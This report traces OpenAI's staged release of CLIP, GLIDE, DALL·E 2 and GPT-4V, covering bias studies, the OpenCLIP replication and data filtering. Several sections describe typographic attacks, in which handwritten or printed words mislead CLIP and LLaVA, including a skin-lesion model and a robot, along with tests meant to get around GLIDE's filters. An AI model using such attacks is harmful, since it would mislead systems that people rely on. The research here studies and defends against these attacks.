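The clearest agreement is on the association between Black people and gorillas. Most of the neuron evidence comes from RN50x4. If that model and ViT-L/14 both had this association, it probably came from something they shared, such as the training data.

The behavioural tests provide almost no evidence about the association between Muslims and terrorism. CLIP gave crime-related labels to Middle Eastern faces less often than to White faces, but "terrorist" was not on the list of labels. FairFace also categorises people by race and does not record their religion. The list also had no label about illegal immigration, although OpenAI's researchers had found a neuron connecting that subject with Latin America.

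These were obvious labels to add. In March 2021 OpenAI had suggested that interpretability tools could help people discover harmful associations before they caused trouble. Five months later, Agarwal and colleagues still reported results for the original list of labels. The neuron findings may have influenced OpenAI's private discussions, but they didn't lead to a new test in that paper.

Studying CLIP's neurons could not have shown how often it would mislabel a face, because that depends on how the whole model scores each label relative to the others.

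### Weights for research only

OpenAI published CLIP's weights with a model card that listed AI researchers as the intended users and called any deployed use, commercial or not, "out of scope". OpenAI advised against even image search in a restricted setting unless the developer had tested it thoroughly with a fixed list of labels. It ruled out surveillance and facial recognition however well the model performed.

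This was advice, not a legal restriction, because OpenAI used the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and has no clause against surveillance. Hugging Face has recorded more than 6.4 million downloads of ViT-L/14 in a single month. Many of these were presumably repeat downloads by software, but the total is still hard to explain by research use alone. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, uses a CLIP text encoder.

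OpenAI kept the training data private throughout. It said in the model card that it would not release the dataset and did not want anyone to use the dataset as the basis for a commercial model. Radford and colleagues called the image–text pairs unfiltered, whereas OpenAI's March post referred to "a curated subset of the internet". According to the model card, OpenAI collected images only from websites with policies against excessively violent and adult images. The descriptions may be compatible, since choosing websites is different from checking each image, but nobody outside the company could check the data to see what that choice had removed.

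### The open replication

Since OpenAI had described its method in detail, other groups could try to train their own CLIP. OpenCLIP, a project that wrote open-source software for this, began in July 2021. Its largest models were trained on data from LAION, a non-profit that publishes collections of image links with captions. LAION-400M has 407 million English pairs, about as many as OpenAI's private dataset, and LAION-2B has 2.3 billion.

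OpenAI kept CLIP's training dataset private, but its first release helped LAION assemble a substitute. According to LAION's *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*, LAION built its largest collection, from which LAION-2B comes, by using ViT-B/32 to filter pictures and text from a public archive of web pages. The model was well suited to this task because it scores how well pictures match captions.

On 15 September 2022, LAION compared its models with OpenAI's. The percentages are accuracy on ImageNet without training on its labels.

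| Model | LAION's training data | OpenCLIP | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 62.9% | 62% |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-2B | 66.6% | 62% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 69% | 69% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72% | 75.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | LAION-2B | 76.6% | none |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 78.0% | none |

With about the same amount of data as OpenAI, the replication matched OpenAI's two smaller models but fell short of its ViT-L/14. It closed that gap by switching to LAION-2B and increasing the number of training examples, counting repeats, from 12 billion to about 32 billion. On a standard test of finding the picture that matches a caption, the resulting ViT-L/14 ranked the right picture in its top five 71.1% of the time, compared with 61% for OpenAI's.

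ViT-H/14 was more accurate on ImageNet than any model OpenAI had published, and open models continued to improve. The project's software page, *open clip*, later listed a ViT-L/14 with 79.2% accuracy, trained on a different public dataset. Open models also let researchers study questions they couldn't study with private ones. In *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning*, Cherti (2023) used them to measure how CLIP's performance grows with model size, data and computation, because most earlier work of this kind had relied on private data and models.

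The larger models took much more computing power to reproduce than the small ones. Training a ViT-B/32 on LAION-400M took 36 hours on 128 Nvidia A100 processors. ViT-H/14 would take about eleven days on 824 A100s at the fastest speed LAION reported for it. Stability AI, an image-generation company, provided the processors for ViT-H/14, and ViT-L/14 was trained on a publicly funded German supercomputer.

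LAION also ran into a technical problem when training its large models. About halfway through, the error rose and stayed high. The team tried many remedies before solving it by switching to a number format that can represent a much wider range of values. They published the solution with their notes so that the next group would not have to work it out again.

### Which models had others already matched?

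OpenAI published each of the withheld models before OpenCLIP matched it. OpenCLIP appeared the same month OpenAI released RN50x16 and ViT-B/16, too late to have trained equivalents. It was still working on a ViT-L/14 in May 2022, four months after OpenAI had published its own and a month after OpenAI's last release. OpenCLIP achieved a full match that September.

Google had reached the same level much earlier but kept its models private. Its ALIGN model, described in February 2021, reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, just above the 76.2% of OpenAI's best CLIP model. That November, *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning*, by Pham, Dai and colleagues, introduced Google's BASIC, which reached 85.7%. According to Cherti, BASIC was trained on 6.6 billion image-text pairs, more than 16 times as many as CLIP.

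These results eroded OpenAI's scientific lead, and by the end of 2021 CLIP was no longer close to the state of the art. They had less effect on risk, because someone who wanted to misuse such a model could not download ALIGN or BASIC. OpenAI's releases of January and April 2022 therefore still gave people something they did not have before.

Even if OpenAI had continued to withhold the larger models, people would probably have had an equivalent by September 2022, about twenty months after the company announced CLIP. LAION needed ViT-B/32 to filter its data, but it did not need the weights of ViT-L/14 to train its own version of that model.

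### Why OpenAI published the rest

OpenAI had explained each stage of GPT-2's release, but neither its *CLIP* repository nor the model card gives a reason for any of the CLIP releases. The repository only has instructions for downloading and running the models. The Decoder mentions that others were trying to reproduce CLIP while OpenAI released its larger models, but doesn't suggest that one led to the other. It is therefore unknown whether the neuron findings, outside research or the prospect of replication determined OpenAI's release decisions.

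The timing offers only weak clues to OpenAI's reasons. No open copy of ViT-L/14 existed in January 2022, so OpenAI can't have been reacting to one, though it may have expected one. Outside researchers had been able to use RN50x4 for ten months by then, and OpenAI had asked for their help and provided a feedback form, but it never said publicly what it had learned from them. In August 2021, Agarwal and colleagues called for more "community exploration" of models like CLIP but did not say whether the largest versions should be released.

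OpenAI appears to have released ViT-L/14 without first removing the biases. The model card still warns of "significant disparities with respect to race and gender" in the crime-related and non-human labels, and refers readers to the tests in the original paper. It mentions no retraining or other change to correct them.

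## What outside researchers learned from the published CLIP models

When OpenAI released the March 2021 models, it asked outside researchers to help find CLIP's biases and weaknesses. Researchers were still studying CLIP in 2026. By then they had dozens of CLIP-style models that OpenCLIP and others had trained on public data, so they could check whether a flaw was specific to OpenAI's models.

### Handwritten labels

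Goh and colleagues measured typographic attacks by printing words on ImageNet photographs. In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested real handwriting. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it, such as a clock with a note reading "taxi". The 1,162 photographs cover 660 objects and 206 words or phrases. The team also made a clean copy of each photograph by covering the writing with the colour of the note.

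Each model had to choose between the object and the handwritten word, so random guessing would be right half the time. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwriting lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. OpenAI's nine models, listed in the table in order of publication, did much worse than most.

| OpenAI model | Published | Clean photographs | With a handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
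| RN50 | January 2021 | 97.8% | 36.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | January 2021 | 96.5% | 60.8% |
| RN101 | March 2021 | 97.9% | 40.1% |
| RN50x4 | March 2021 | 98.2% | 32.9% |
| RN50x16 | July 2021 | 98.8% | 37.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | July 2021 | 97.6% | 39.7% |
| RN50x64 | January 2022 | 99.0% | 32.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | January 2022 | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| ViT-L/14@336px | April 2022 | 99.2% | 33.9% |

Eight of the nine CLIP models chose the written word more often than the object. The exception was ViT-B/32, one of the first two models OpenAI published. A researcher who tested only that model would have badly underestimated the problem in every later one, while testing only RN50, published the same month, would have given a roughly accurate estimate. Westerhoff and colleagues found that models with smaller patches were generally easier to fool. ViT-B/32 has the largest patches of OpenAI's four vision transformers,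 which may make handwriting harder for it to read.

Across the 99 models, vulnerability varied with the training data but not noticeably with the number of parameters. A ViT-B/32 trained on 128 million examples from the public DataComp collection scored about 90% with or without the handwriting, probably because it had not learned to read well enough for the words to mislead it. The same design trained on 13 billion DataComp examples scored 98.9% on the clean photographs but only 79.3% on those with handwriting.

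### Where CLIP reads

A vision transformer represents each patch of a picture as a list of numbers, called a token. It also has an extra "class token" that gathers information about the whole picture. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information between tokens, and each head's attention weights determine how much it copies from each token. CLIP compares only the final class token with the captions, so a word written in the picture can change the answer only if information about it reaches that token.

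In *Dyslexify* (first released as *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that carry information about printed words to the class token. They tested five OpenCLIP models on pictures with a misleading word printed on each. After every layer, they applied two linear probes to the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the network. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half to above 99%.

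The team next took 10,000 photographs that contained little writing and added text at the bottom of each. For every head and picture, they calculated

*t* = (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

and added up the results over all the pictures. A few heads scored far above the rest, all in the second half of the network. The word probe began its sharp improvement only after the layers that contained them.

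A head can attend to text without affecting the answer, so the team tested the heads by switching them off:

1. They ranked the heads by score.
2. Starting at the top, they set a head's contribution to the class token to zero.
3. They left the head off if this raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and otherwise restored it.
4. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point, or once ten heads in a row had failed to help.

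The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories. For the "text blurred" column, the team left CLIP unchanged and used separate software to find and blur any writing in each picture.

| OpenCLIP model | Heads switched off | Misleading word, original model | Misleading word, heads off | Misleading word, text blurred | Ordinary pictures, original model | Ordinary pictures, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
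| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

Switching off at most about a tenth of the heads recovered about 60% of the lost accuracy in ViT-G and over 70% in the other four models. It also made the models much worse at reading. ViT-B's accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 30.5 points to 25.0%, so the change suits only uses that don't require reading text.

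Blurring worked better on every model and doesn't require CLIP's weights, so someone who only wants protection may prefer it, though it adds a step for every picture. The experiment with the attention heads is more useful for explaining the attacks. Attacks weakened as the team gradually shifted these heads' attention away from the patches and strengthened as the team shifted it back, so the heads help cause the problem.

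Hufe and colleagues also tested a model that doctors might use, a version of OpenCLIP's ViT-L specialised for skin lesions. On one melanoma test, misleading words reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the reading heads brought it back to 81.4%. By May 2026, *Not What You Asked For* had used stickers to attack a household robot that handles objects.

### Naming the parts of a representation

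Goh and colleagues had mostly studied single neurons in a ResNet. In a vision transformer, the final representation of a picture is a sum of contributions from individual attention heads and other components. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023), by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, used this to describe heads in words. CLIP represents captions in the same space as pictures, so researchers can compare a head's contribution with many short descriptions and keep those that fit best. If the best descriptions for a head are all names of colours, the head probably deals with colour.

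*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) applied the method to ViT-L/14, using pictures of people in 42 professions, and found heads that carried information about gender or age. When the researchers corrected for those heads, the answers that changed tended to move towards the person's real occupation. They describe the evidence as preliminary.

*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) used a simpler experiment to find where CLIP's gender bias was. It retrained the image encoder and the text encoder separately to reduce the bias. Retraining only the image encoder eliminated the measured gender gap in one test and nearly eliminated it in another, which suggests that most of this bias was in the image encoder. In PaliGemma 2, a Google model that answers questions about pictures, most of the bias was on the text side.

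### Tracing a wrong answer to a feature

By 2025 researchers were also training sparse autoencoders on CLIP. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, combined one with a way to measure how much each feature contributes to an answer. Their method has four steps:

1. **Find the features.** They trained a sparse autoencoder on the class token after the last layer. It had 30,000 features, of which at most 64 could be active for any picture.
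2. **Name them.** For each feature, they collected the pictures that activated it most. A separate, small CLIP-style model then chose the ImageNet category name that best matched those pictures.
3. **Measure each contribution.** Let *y* be the similarity between a picture and a caption, and *aⱼ* the activation of feature *j*. Its contribution is approximately *Rⱼ* = *aⱼ* × ∂*y*/∂*aⱼ*, where the second factor is how quickly *y* rises with *aⱼ*. If *aⱼ* is 2 and the slope is 0.03, removing the feature should lower the similarity by about 0.06.
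4. **Look for surprises.** They calculated the mean *μⱼ* and standard deviation *σⱼ* of the contribution over real pictures of the category. For a new picture they computed *z* = (*Rⱼ* − *μⱼ*)/*σⱼ*, flagged values above 3, and inspected the flagged features by hand.

Suppose CLIP confidently labels a picture of a building site "crane", meaning the bird. A feature for machinery will contribute far more than it does in pictures of birds, so the method flags it.

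Dreyer and colleagues found over 220 failures in this way, caused by words with two meanings, compound names such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, or misleading visual cues. To check step 3, they set features to zero in order of estimated contribution and confirmed that the similarity fell much faster than when they removed features at random. Step 2 is less reliable, because the model that names the features may share CLIP's mistakes. Most features also had no clear visual theme, although the most active ones tended to be easier to interpret.

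The most worrying example came from a linear classifier that Dreyer and colleagues trained on the melanoma model's representations to distinguish melanomas from other skin lesions. One of the features that counted most strongly against melanoma responded to a red tint in the background. When the team made the pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The team then retrained the classifier with random changes to the red feature so that it would rely less on redness. After that, the same tint lowered its accuracy on melanomas by only 5.1 percentage points, instead of 20.6.

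Anyone able to submit pictures could have found the error by tinting them red, but few people would have thought to try it. The idea for the test came from looking inside the model.

Removing a misleading cue is often harder than finding it. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) switched off features for blond hair, which can mislead CLIP when it classifies celebrities by gender. Accuracy for the group CLIP did worst on rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. In a second test, CLIP classified birds as land birds or waterbirds, a task where the background can mislead it. Switching off background features raised accuracy for the worst group only from 22.4% to 24.6%. When the researchers accepted a loss of up to four points for other groups, they reached 36.6%, still worse than guessing. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) later reported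 substantial gains in fairness on FairFace and the celebrity photographs, using a different way of selecting and removing features.

### More data and more bias

Outsiders couldn't study how OpenAI's private dataset had shaped CLIP's biases, but they could compare OpenCLIP's models trained on LAION-400M with those trained on the larger LAION-2B. Abeba Birhane and colleagues did this in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), using portraits from the Chicago Face Database and labels that included "human being", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

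| Result for "criminal" | Trained on LAION-400M | Trained on LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, Black women | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Average score, Black men | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Share of Black women with this as the top label | 21.2% | 41.3% |

The figure for "human being" across all the portraits fell by nearly half, from 0.186 to 0.094. OpenAI's model gave people offensive labels slightly more often than its LAION-400M replication did.

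CLIP's scale factor can exaggerate changes in the average scores, but it never changes which label comes first, and the share of top labels also nearly doubled. Both measures still depend on the list of labels, as OpenAI had found in its own tests.

One possible cause is that the larger dataset contained proportionally more hateful material. Birhane and colleagues reported this in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), according to the summary in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). But the two datasets differ in other ways, so comparing the models can't establish the cause.

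Other researchers found that more data can help with a different kind of bias. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) tested models on the pictures most likely to mislead them, such as cars in unusual surroundings, and those trained on more data generally did better. This doesn't contradict Birhane's result, because a model that has learned to ignore the background may still attach demeaning labels to people.

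### Can a small model warn about a large one?

Staged release assumes that what people learn from a small model will help the developer decide about a larger one. Birhane's group later tested 14 CLIP-style models, and the results weaken that assumption. According to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, switching the training data from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in some large models, but lowered it in some smaller ones. A developer who tried the new data on a small model first could have concluded that it reduced the problem, then made it worse by using the same data for a large model.

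OpenAI's situation was easier because it trained all its CLIP models on the same dataset. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models with 55 architectures and 26 training datasets. The dataset was the strongest predictor of social bias, while architecture made little difference. The broad associations in RN50x4 were therefore probably also present in ViT-L/14. The study also found that datasets filtered to improve a model's performance tended to produce more bias, so a developer can't assume that "cleaner" data will be fairer.

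Model size was a poor predictor of some other problems. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* compared models that differed only in size. The larger model almost always did better on ImageNet, but not reliably on the pictures chosen to mislead it. The handwriting results are consistent with this, since ViT-B/32 was much less vulnerable than the larger vision transformers OpenAI trained on the same data.

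Developers can therefore use a small model to learn what to test for in a larger one. They still need to test the larger model, because it may have the same flaw to a very different degree.

### Models built on CLIP

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) reported that most open-source chat models that accept images used an existing CLIP encoder to process them. The researchers looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP represents almost identically despite visible differences, such as a detail that another vision model picks up, and asked chat models about those differences. All the models struggled, including OpenAI's GPT-4V, though its result is harder to attribute to CLIP because OpenAI hasn't published the model's design.

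Westerhoff and colleagues measured a clearer case in LLaVA, a family of open chat models that combine a language model with an image encoder. Every version they tested used OpenAI's ViT-L/14@336px as the encoder. They showed the models the same photographs and asked them to choose between the object and the written word.

| Model | Clean photographs | With a handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14@336px alone | 99.2% | 33.9% |
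| LLaVA-Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |

The smaller LLaVA models were nearly as easy to fool as CLIP, or somewhat harder, as one would expect if they inherited the weakness. The largest did far better with the same encoder, so the encoder must still pass on enough information about the object, and a stronger language model can make better use of it. Two newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, were even harder to fool, scoring 91.1% and 96.8% with the handwriting.

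Westerhoff and colleagues hypothesize that LLaVA inherits its weakness to handwriting from its encoder. When they replaced the encoder with one that had resisted handwriting better on its own, LLaVA did not clearly become more robust, and its overall performance fell. Switching off CLIP's reading heads may not help LLaVA either. Hufe and colleagues point out that this defence protects only the class token. LLaVA also uses the tokens for individual patches, which still contain the text.

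CLIP can also influence models that don't contain it, because developers often use it to filter training data, as LAION did. Westerhoff and colleagues compared two ViT-B/16 models from OpenCLIP. The one trained on an unfiltered collection scored 88.7% with the handwriting, while the one trained on pictures selected by OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 71.2%. They suspect the selection passed on CLIP's weakness. A likely reason is that CLIP recognizes written words, so it rates a picture with its caption written on it as an excellent match for that caption.

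### Review after publication

Nearly all of this research came too late to affect OpenAI's decisions about CLIP. *Dyslexify* appeared in August 2025, more than four years after Goh and colleagues described the typographic attack. *Dyslexify* provides modified OpenCLIP models that resist the attack, but these protect only people who switch to them. If OpenAI had kept CLIP on its own servers, it could have blurred the writing in every user's pictures without requiring a download.

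Outside research can also help attackers. Hufe and colleagues warn that someone could design text to attract more attention from the heads they identified. Westerhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their photographs could help people develop better attacks, but think the benefits for defence are greater.

The main argument for publishing the models is that outsiders would otherwise have found these flaws much harder to discover and explain. This is most convincing for the research on heads and features, which requires access to the model's internal activity, and weaker for behavioural tests. Westerhoff and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 through their developers' servers. Similarly, a hosted CLIP that returned its scores would have allowed much of the work on handwriting and labels. But Birhane's comparison also needed models whose training data was public, and OpenAI never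 offered any.

OpenAI itself had discovered the typographic attack and the association between Black people and gorillas, so finding some serious flaws didn't require publishing the models. OpenAI's release also deserves only part of the credit for what outsiders found later. Hufe and colleagues worked on OpenCLIP's models, and Birhane's main comparison was between models trained on LAION's data, though LAION had used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to assemble the larger dataset.

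## GLIDE, DALL·E 2 and GPT-4 with vision: a filtered small model and gradual access

OpenAI eventually published every CLIP model, but CLIP can only compare images with text. The company was more careful with models that generate images. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, December 2021) described an image generator with 3.5 billion parameters. OpenAI kept that model private and published a version with 300 million parameters, trained on filtered data.

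### How GLIDE makes a picture

GLIDE is a diffusion model. To train one, researchers add random noise *ε* to a real picture and have a network estimate that noise from the noisy picture *xₜ* and its caption *c*. If *e* is the network's estimate, training minimises

‖*ε* − *e*(*xₜ*, *c*)‖²

The model makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at a time. GLIDE's main network works on pictures of only 64 × 64 pixels, so OpenAI trained a second network, with 1.5 billion parameters, to enlarge them to 256 × 256.

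The team also wanted the pictures to follow their captions more closely. At each step they ran the network twice, once with the caption and once with an empty one (∅), and exaggerated the difference:

*ê* = *e*(*xₜ*, ∅) + *s* · [*e*(*xₜ*, *c*) − *e*(*xₜ*, ∅)]

At *s* = 1 this changes nothing, and at *s* = 3 the caption has three times its normal influence. Researchers call this guidance.

Human judges preferred GLIDE's pictures to those of the first DALL·E 87% of the time for realism and 69% of the time for matching the caption, even though CLIP had picked out DALL·E's best attempts. GLIDE could also fill in an erased part of a photograph from a typed description (inpainting). Nichol and colleagues warned that releasing the model without safeguards would greatly reduce the skill needed to make convincing disinformation or deepfakes.

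### What OpenAI filtered out

For the public version, the team collected several hundred million images from the internet, mostly different from those used for CLIP and DALL·E. They then removed pictures of people, violent images and hate symbols.

To build the filter for people, the team labelled several thousand images by hand, ran them through CLIP's image encoder, and trained a classifier on the encoder's outputs. They set the classifier's threshold to miss less than 1% of the pictures containing people. A first version used ViT-B/32 and missed some people who were poorly lit or partly hidden. Switching to ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, fixed every such case the team had seen.

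They checked another 1,024 images and found no people that the filter had missed. The filter could still have missed people in about 0.3% of images, which would leave up to about 900,000 pictures of people in a dataset of 300 million.

For violence, the team searched the dataset for words such as "weapon", trained a similar classifier, and improved it over several rounds by labelling borderline images. The same kind of search found hardly any hate symbols, so they used a search engine to collect images of swastikas and Confederate flags. They expected the resulting filter to miss symbols that are less familiar in the United States.

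These classifiers used CLIP's internal activity much as a probe does, but to sort training pictures. They revealed nothing about the inside of GLIDE.

### What the small model could still do

The team tested the filtered model with prompts designed to get around the restrictions, and it never produced a recognisable human. They also generated images from 30,000 of its training captions, inspected those closest to the original images, and found no faithful copies.

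People who download a model can combine it with others, so the team tested the filtered model in a public program that uses CLIP to steer a diffusion model. At each step, the program changes the picture slightly to raise CLIP's score for how well it matches the caption. CLIP had been trained on pictures of people, and with CLIP steering it, the filtered model produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery.

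The team then compared this with the same program running an older public diffusion model. The older model's results were about as good, and often more recognisable. This direct test of marginal risk suggested that the filtered model added little risk. But the comparison was favourable partly because OpenAI had already published CLIP, and each release raises the baseline for judging the next one.

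Nichol and colleagues acknowledged several remaining problems:

- The filtered model could still do inpainting, and they left its potential for misuse to further research.
- It drew more pink toys and stuffed animals for "toys for girls" than for "toys for boys".
- For "a religious place", it tended to draw buildings that looked like churches. Guidance made this worse, which makes sense because guidance exaggerates whatever the model associates with a caption.
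- It was worse at drawing harmless symbols, such as an orange triangle, possibly because it had learned from less data.

The GLIDE paper reports no test of whether fine-tuning on photographs of people could restore what the filter had removed. OpenAI later justified its strict filtering for DALL·E 2 by saying that it is easier to teach a model something new than to make it forget. That is reassuring when only the developer can train the model, but much less so once the weights are public and others can fine-tune it.

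The reduction in size probably gave less protection than the filter. The team had also trained a 300-million-parameter model on unfiltered data. Human ratings imply that judges would have preferred the full model to this one only about 65% of the time for realism and 60% for matching the caption, with each model at its best guidance setting. The small model had more trouble combining several objects correctly, but it could often make a realistic picture. OpenAI's decision therefore relied mainly on changes to the training data, which it checked with behavioural tests.

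### Widening access to DALL·E 2

OpenAI published no weights for its next image generator, DALL·E 2. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, 23 outside testers examined it in February 2022 and advised limiting it to trusted users. OpenAI started with such a group and widened access over about five months.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL·E 2 | Scale OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
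| April | 200 artists, researchers and trusted users | None |
| May 18 | Up to 1,000 more people a week | Over 3 million images so far |
| July 20 | 1 million people invited over the following weeks | None |
| September | Anyone who signed up | Over 1.5 million users, making more than 2 million images a day |

The September figures come from OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Its timeline puts several earlier steps a month too early, but the timeline in an archived copy matches the dated announcements.

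The clearest evidence about misuse came in May, when Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations and deactivated the accounts. This amounts to fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 such images. The figure excludes images that users neither downloaded nor shared publicly, and violations that OpenAI missed. OpenAI had also chosen these users because it trusted them, so the figure was weak evidence about how strangers would behave.

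Widening access by 1,000 people a week was a sensible way to test the safety system. Jang said that OpenAI hoped to speed up as it gained confidence in that system, but didn't say what violation rate would justify it. OpenAI's announcements in July and September gave no updated rate, although the number of users had grown enormously.

In May, OpenAI was still asking users not to share photorealistic images that included faces. By July, it was relying on technical restrictions, and its main concern was realistic faces of real people rather than invented ones. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) says that the system rejected uploaded images with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and that OpenAI had also tried to stop it from producing photorealistic faces of real individuals.

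In July, OpenAI said the preview had helped it make its filters more accurate, and in September it said further improvements had made wider access possible. Competition may also have mattered. VentureBeat noted in *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* that Midjourney had opened its generator to the public in July and that Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion in August. OpenAI's September post mentioned neither, and the timing alone can't show how much they influenced the decision to widen access.

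### How a filter removed women

For DALL·E 2, OpenAI left people in the training data but filtered out graphic violence and sexual content. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with the same settings, one on the full data and the other on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit material. But when OpenAI prompted both models with "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

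OpenAI suspected two causes. The original data might have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, so even a perfectly accurate filter would have removed more images of women than of men. The classifier might also have wrongly treated some ordinary pictures of women as sexual. OpenAI had set the filter to catch nearly every image that violated its content policy, even if that meant many false alarms. The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images didn't violate the policy.

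To measure the effect of filtering, OpenAI counted words in the captions before and after. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined total to about 48%. This seems too small to explain the results for CEOs. The losses may have been concentrated in certain kinds of pictures, and guidance may have exaggerated the imbalance, as it did with the churches. OpenAI didn't publish a count of women in the generated images, so the size of the change there is unknown.

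OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It gave the example of a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs, only a third of the remaining pictures show dogs, and counting each of those twice restores the balance.

The real dataset had no such neat categories, so OpenAI calculated the weights automatically:

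1. It drew equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets.
2. It trained a linear probe on a small CLIP model to guess which dataset each image came from.
3. It gave each remaining image *x* the weight

*w*(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) / P(filtered | *x*)

If the probe gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In the example with animals, dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so a dog picture gets a weight of (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 and a cat picture gets (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75. Each dog then counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

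OpenAI kept the probe simple because it wanted to find the broad categories of images that had become rarer. A more powerful classifier might instead have learned exactly which images the filter removed.

After reweighting, "woman" was only 1% less frequent than in the original data, and "man" was 1% more frequent. OpenAI's post swaps the two words when reporting these results, but The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects* has them in the right order. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, the model's pictures for the biased examples became much more like those of the unfiltered model.

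This undid the bias the filter had added, but not the bias already in the data. The unfiltered model had also drawn mostly male CEOs. In July 2022, OpenAI therefore added a separate technique, in the system around the model, for prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender. According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after this change.

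### Pictures copied from the training data

Earlier versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced training images, which OpenAI also traced to the makeup of its dataset. When the company tested 50,000 captions, it found a few hundred true copies. Nearly all were simple graphics with many near-duplicates in the dataset, such as a clock showing one o'clock, two o'clock and so on.

OpenAI sorted the dataset into groups of similar images and looked for duplicates within each group, because comparing every pair of images would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. In a test on part of the data, this method found 85% of the duplicates, and repeating it with five different groupings found 97%. Removing duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter. OpenAI then trained a new model on the remaining images, tested it on the same 50,000 captions, and found no copies. Human judges slightly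 preferred the new model's pictures.

OpenAI found the problem through behavioural tests, identified a possible cause in the training data, and trained a new model to confirm that removing the cause worked. The company didn't need to know how the network stored the pictures. Outsiders could not repeat the work because they had neither the weights nor the dataset.

### Holding back GPT-4's vision

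GPT-4 with vision, or GPT-4V, takes pictures as input and answers in text. OpenAI finished training it in 2022 and began giving selected users access in March 2023, when it announced GPT-4. Most people couldn't use it until it came to ChatGPT that autumn. Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision* dates the ChatGPT announcement to September 25 and says developers could use the model in their own software from November 6.

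Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for visually impaired people, was among the first to try GPT-4 with vision. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers used it between March and early August to get descriptions of photographs. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Some reported that the model made basic errors with great confidence, such as telling one of them that a menu included an item that wasn't there. Errors became less frequent and less severe during the test, but Be My Eyes still warned people not to use the tool for reading prescriptions or crossing the street.

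The pilot also showed a drawback of OpenAI's restrictions. Many testers wanted to know what people looked like, including their own relatives, and pointed out that sighted people can see this for themselves. OpenAI decided to work towards letting the Be My Eyes tool describe faces without naming anyone. A test that counted only harmful answers would not have shown how much these descriptions mattered to blind users.

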